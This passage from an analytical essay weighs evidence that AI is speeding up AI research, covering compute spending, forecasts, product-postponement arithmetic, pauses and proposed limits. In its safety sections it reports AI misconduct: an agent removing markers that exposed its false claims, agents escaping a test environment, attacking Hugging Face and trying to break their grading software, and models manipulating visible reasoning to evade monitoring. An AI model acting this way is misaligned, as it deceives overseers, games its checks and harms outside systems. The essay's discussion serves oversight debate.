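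The researchers also described how AI could get more out of the same chips. It could remove subtle bugs before a run starts, monitor every run, and stop the hopeless ones early. It could also replace some large experiments with many small ones. Some expected a lot from this and others expected little. AI would help small experiments most because programming makes up more of their cost. But some methods work only in large models, and a laboratory that tested only small ones would miss them.

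So far, no company has had to do its research on a fixed amount of compute. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this pays for serving customers, but the company can also give its researchers many more chips than before.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this changes how to read METR's result. If AI makes researchers more productive, each additional chip for experiments becomes more useful, so Anthropic has a strong reason to add chips. Suppose AI doubles researchers' output and the company also doubles their compute beyond its usual growth. Research then goes twice as fast, but by the same rule AI alone would have made it only 1.46 times as fast. AI therefore accounts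 for 46 percent of the increase, far below METR's guess of about 80 percent. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used for experiments. However, Tadepalli infers the extra research compute largely from Anthropic's incentives, and the public can't see how Anthropic divides its chips.

If Tadepalli is right, part of the speed-up will last only as long as spending keeps growing this fast. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends almost $40 billion a year. If that quadrupled every year, it would exceed $2.5 trillion in three years, which no company could pay.

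### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so both sides of this argument can cite the paper.

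The two statements are consistent, because a laboratory may run thousands of experiments to find a method that makes the final training run cheap. An explosion on a fixed supply of chips would require companies to make much better models without much bigger training runs, and the cheap run shows that this is possible. But Anthropic found its methods while its spending on compute was quadrupling every year, so the run doesn't show that a company can find such methods without a growing supply of chips.

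The figure also covers most of the models, but not all. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The scores of these largest models are the most useful for judging whether progress is accelerating.

Kaplan's data also show that S is hard to define. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gains came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining, so pretraining loss doesn't reflect them.

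Radar Digital, by contrast, reports METR's estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, while progress in their capabilities has not sped up to match. An economist who measured S by loss would see an explosion starting at OpenAI, but would see a much more modest change using capability scores. Researchers don't yet agree on why the two measures have diverged.

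### AI 2027: from coder to researcher

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, gives dates for the explosion. In March 2027 a leading company builds a superhuman coder, an AI that programs as well as the company's best engineer, works faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. This is close to Steinberger's minimum viable AGI. About five months later the company has a superhuman AI researcher, which also has the research taste that today's agents lack.

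The forecasters got such a short gap by first guessing how long people would need to get from one milestone to the other without help from AI. They then divided this by the speed-up from AI, which they put at 5 times for the superhuman coder and 25 times for the superhuman researcher. If people alone would need four years, the step would take just under ten months at five times the speed. It would take just under five months if the speed-up rose smoothly from 5 to 25 along the way.

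Both inputs are open to doubt. By the bottleneck formula, even an infinitely fast coder makes research five times as fast only if programming was 80 percent of the work, although plentiful code can replace some of the other work. Nobody knows how many years of human work it would take to turn a great AI programmer into a great AI researcher, because nobody has done it yet.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published the best-known critique, which concerned the forecast for the superhuman coder. One version of the forecast assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do would take 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only ten times as long as the first, so the curve reaches infinity within a few years almost wherever it starts. titotal argued that the forecasters had too little evidence for this curve, even though its shape nearly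 determined the date they predicted.

The forecasters then moved their predicted dates later, until METR's report on Anthropic led them to move the dates earlier. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November all of them expected one in 2027. They now define a superhuman researcher as an AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

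From METR's figures, they calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the company five months ahead of the scenario. They then forecast in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, even without further acceleration. Extending the levels of automation that Anthropic reports gave late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, in which automation speeds up research, gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure.

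The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the methods start from METR's report or Anthropic's data about itself. If AI explains less than half of Anthropic's speed-up, as Tadepalli argues, the 1.7 falls to 1.5 or lower, and all the forecasts that depend on it move later.

The 1.7 was also unlikely under the forecasters' own model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that the model was too slow, and they list several possible reasons without settling on one. But the low probability is also a reason to check the 1.7 itself, and they said they wrote the update in a hurry. A model that has just missed by this much also deserves less trust in its next forecast, whether that forecast is early or late.

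### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra goes further. In the subtitle of her November post, which calculated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers, she warns that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year."

By the end of the calculation, AI multiplied researchers' output about tenfold. Cotra compares this to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. This is better than having ten times as many employees, who would get in one another's way, and Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved the same for Anthropic.

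The extrapolation then assumes that the multiplier will keep growing as the models improve. A month of work at Anthropic may now produce what a year used to. The next models would therefore arrive sooner and shorten the time again. Cotra considers this a reasonable default. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) shares the alarm and reads the word "naively" in Cotra's post as an acknowledgment that this is a simplification.

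The assumption has some support. A one-time gain should fade as the easy ideas run out, but Anthropic's faster pace has lasted about a year. Cotra points out that if AI caused most of it, AI must have been helping more and more. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

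The bottleneck formula gives a reason to doubt that research would keep getting faster. To make researchers ten times as productive at their old mix of work, agents have to remove at least 90 percent of the time it takes. A hundredfold gain requires removing at least 99 percent, which means cutting the remaining time by another nine-tenths. In August, Anthropic rated none of its research as fully automated, and people still supervised or directed all of it. The tasks that remain are likely to be the hardest for AI, so the next tenfold gain could be much harder to get than the last one.

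The need for experiments also limits how much research can speed up. Cotra's calculation gives experiments the same weight as labor, so a hundredfold gain in researchers' output would make the search for better methods only ten times as fast as it was without AI. Even that assumes labor can keep replacing compute at the same rate, which is doubtful because the interviewed researchers expected little from a 900-fold increase.

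Other forecasters made similar revisions that month. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects many of these revisions, along with skeptics' views, and presents them as reactions to the METR report, so they are closer to several readings of one report than to several pieces of evidence. Patel's separate argument is that AI has advanced very quickly in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Much of AI research can be checked too, but often only by running an expensive experiment.

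Public data can't yet show whether the acceleration is compounding. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's scores on Epoch's index have risen along a roughly straight line since they sped up in late 2025. Cotra can reply that even a straight line requires more and more help from AI. But Anthropic's late start on reasoning models could produce the same line even if AI did nothing to speed up research. The next year should provide better evidence. If Cotra is right, Anthropic's scores should rise by clearly more than their recent 29 points a year. If coding agents gave research a one-time boost, the scores should rise by less.

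## Should a laboratory put self-improvement first?

A laboratory has to divide its chips now, before anyone knows whether the acceleration will compound. As a business strategy, building coding agents first makes sense for a company that is short of chips and has several other products to build later. The safety argument for it is weaker because it depends on safety research keeping pace with everything else the agents speed up, which OpenAI says it can't assume.

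### When waiting is faster

Suppose a video generator would take W months of work if a laboratory started today. The laboratory could instead spend T months building coding agents that make the later work s times faster. It would then finish the generator after T + W/s months, which is sooner than W only if:

T < W(1 − 1/s)

For a project that would take 24 months now, the rule gives these limits:

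| Speed-up of the later work (s) | Longest delay that still pays off (T) |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | about 5.5 months |
| 2 times | 12 months |
| 3 times | 16 months |

Short projects are worth postponing only briefly. If the agents double the speed of the work, an app that takes six months is worth delaying for at most three months.

Only the speed-up on the postponed product matters. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast as before, but that doesn't mean anyone could build a video generator twice as fast. If agents did 60 percent of the work three times as fast but couldn't shorten the rest, which was training time, the project would go only 1.67 times as fast. The longest worthwhile delay would drop from 16 months to just under ten.

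The rule also makes waiting look better than it is, because it leaves out the help that a laboratory which starts now could get later by buying agents from a competitor. Suppose agents that double the speed of work will be on sale in a year. A laboratory that starts the video generator today does half the work by then and the other half in the next six months, so it finishes after 18 months. One that waits for the agents finishes after 24. Postponing the generator therefore makes sense only if the chips and people it frees produce agents much sooner than the laboratory could buy them, or much better ones. A small video company should probably buy access to an agent such as Codex instead of building its own.

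On the other hand, one set of agents can speed up many products. If the same team has three 24-month projects to do one after another, it has 72 months of work. It could spend up to 36 months building agents that double its speed and still finish no later. This helps explain why the strategy appeals to companies that want to build nearly everything eventually.

The rule leaves out money and competitors. OpenAI saved money by closing Sora, but postponing a profitable product would be much more expensive. Users may also settle on a competitor's product in the meantime. The laboratory may then need a far better product to win them back, which makes W larger.

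Finally, the rule assumes that the laboratory will return to the postponed product on schedule, but it may not if its chips keep becoming more valuable for research.

OpenAI's decision still looks reasonable because the product it gave up earned little. Google has less reason to make the same choice, since it can fund both self-improvement and other products.

### Agents that work on safety

Supporters also argue that coding agents could make AI safer. OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and Steinberger wanted copies of his coding model to work on alignment. Some evidence suggests this could work. Claude agents have already beaten two human researchers on a safety problem, although that problem had a clear score.

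Many safety problems have no such score. A computer can easily measure whether a new method makes training faster, but it is much harder to measure whether a model would behave differently if it thought nobody was watching. Agents may therefore speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. Suppose a dangerous model and a reliable way to control it are both 24 months away. If agents make capability research twice as fast and safety research 1.3 times as fast, the model arrives after 12 months and the way to control it after about 18 and a half. The laboratory would then have the model for about six months without a reliable way to control it. It could avoid this by giving safety research more chips or by holding the model back.

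In its September report on the use of agents in research, OpenAI acknowledged that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement with aligned models. It added that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote at the same time that companies were gradually losing one of their main ways to monitor models, reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Newer models can manipulate this text and can do some complex tasks without writing any. Even so, he thought the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this circular because it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI.

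The argument isn't circular if the danger comes from somebody else's model. A company that expects criminals to have a model that is good at hacking next year has a good reason to build a better one now and use it to repair software. But the repairs don't protect anyone from the company's own model, and the company has to trust that model to make them. Pachocki seems to recognize this problem, since he also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

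### Should the careful developer get there first?

Another safety argument is that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so it would be better for a careful company to do it. In its June essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic wrote that slowing down would probably be good if it worked, but that it "could leave everyone less safe" if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. If one company paused alone, the main effect would be to change which company was in the lead.

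Amodei (2026) gives a more attractive version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants Anthropic to show that careful practices are possible, rather than rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He thinks competition for staff will make other companies copy these practices. When someone turns down another company for Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell that company why. He says the company usually becomes much more interested in the practice after a few such refusals.

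This argument works best for the company in the lead, and Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field. The evidence for that is good. OpenAI called Anthropic's success with business customers a wake-up call and moved its chips to coding. If a careful company's progress makes two competitors hurry, the world may have less time to prepare than if the company had done nothing. Every company can also think of itself as the careful one, so the argument gives all of them a reason to go faster.

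Amodei also says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, and they would have less advanced algorithms and models to steal. China would probably slow less than the United States, since it also has good researchers of its own, but a month's delay in the United States would still shorten the American lead by less than a month.

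### Why start with the riskiest ability?

The main safety objection is that the strategy starts with the ability people are most likely to lose control of. A video generator can do harm, for example by faking a politician's speech, but it doesn't build the next video generator. Amodei, whose company is further along this path than most, thinks self-improvement could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

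An agent that works on its successor may write some of the tests and monitoring software that people use to catch problems. If an agent that sometimes cheats on tests writes ones that are easy to cheat on, training will reward the same habit in its successor, which may be better at hiding it. Anthropic warns that today's rare faults could compound in this way, growing more common and less understood until people lose control of the models. No experiment has shown this happening over many generations, but an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment removed the markers that researchers used to detect its false claims.

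A model that is very good at code is also likely to be good at breaking into computers. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They also tried to break into the software grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack already shows that coding agents can be dangerous without being generally intelligent.

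Supporters can answer that the strategy doesn't require full self-improvement. A laboratory could use agents only to make its researchers faster, and OpenAI says that having useful research agents doesn't mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement. However, each additional step of automation brings a further advantage, so there is no obvious place to stop. A company would have to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it under pressure from competitors.

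### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI has shown that a leading company can stop some of its training. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research computers, it temporarily shut down the service in which its models trained. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning fell sharply, and between 20 July and 6 August most of the chips working on GPT-6 Astra-class models were testing the new safety and security measures.

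The next restriction was narrower and had a different effect. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decrease.

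Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the training that OpenAI analyzed. Out of every 100 chips, about 15 were moved off Astra and 13 of those went to other models, so the total fell by only about 2 percent.

The restriction may still have succeeded, since OpenAI wanted Astra in a more secure place and training a weaker model is probably less dangerous. But the company's research continued, and results from the other models could help it build Astra's successor. Anyone who wants to slow AI research as a whole has to consider all the chips, including those that a restriction frees up.

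OpenAI paused again in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Each pause followed an incident. A laboratory that waits for an incident before pausing will pause too late if the first serious incident is irreversible.

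### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic has tried to define a warning sign in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

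In early November, Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic already has. She works at METR, but she took no part in its study of Anthropic and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

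It is hard to say who is right, because METR's measured speed-up of 1.9 is close to 2 and uncertain. The second part of the test requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so METR's guess that AI explains most of the acceleration would be enough. If Tadepalli is right that extra chips for experiments explain more than half of the acceleration, Anthropic would have a better case that it hasn't reached the threshold.

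Still, an early warning is most useful if the company acts on it before being certain. By September, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI. That is hard to reconcile with waiting for the estimate to rise from 1.9 to 2.

### Fourteen days

At the end of November, Amodei announced a small "speed limit" on AI. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The rule appears to let Anthropic use the new model for safety research during those two weeks.

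Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that the world is six generations of Claude away from a critical level of capability, so six such waits would add up to 12 weeks. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The law he proposes would cause a longer delay. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants it to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, or 12 to 18 months over six generations. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because the previous model could keep working during the wait.

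One advantage of a fixed wait is that it sets a minimum time between generations. If every model has to wait 14 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, however fast research becomes. A 90-day wait would allow about four. So the rule would hardly slow Anthropic today, but it would slow it much more if research sped up greatly.

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the start of training for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Six weeks or more is a larger sacrifice than 14 days, though it is a single delay and not a rule.

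Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that even the proposed law wouldn't be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Their disagreement is partly about how hard alignment is, which nobody has reliably estimated.

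### Agreeing on a limit

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. To pass each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

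They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rank models in the same order.

Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's own results, even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute, because a company with a more efficient method can build a much better model with the same compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who prefers perplexity for this reason. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one of several measures.

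Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, but he objected to using perplexity as the limit. He said that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. The last problem is particularly awkward for a limit on coding agents, which get much of their skill from reinforcement learning.

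Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would allow. Among models that anyone can download, he found that those with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best ones. If this result also holds for the leading companies' models, such a limit could at most halve the pace of improvement. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially since companies under a limit would work harder on the other ways to improve a model.

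Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Checking may be the hardest part. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but noted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Amodei says some kinds of agreement between competitors would also be legally difficult without the government's support.

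Some people doubt that the companies mean it. Scientific American reported that skeptics saw Anthropic's June proposal as business strategy because it came days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares. It also quoted someone who was sure that Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, would never slow down. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the 14-day wait, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much.

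Published measurements would make such promises easier to judge. Anthropic has proposed that laboratories report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. If every laboratory published figures like OpenAI's on Astra, readers could tell whether a limit had slowed research or only moved it elsewhere.
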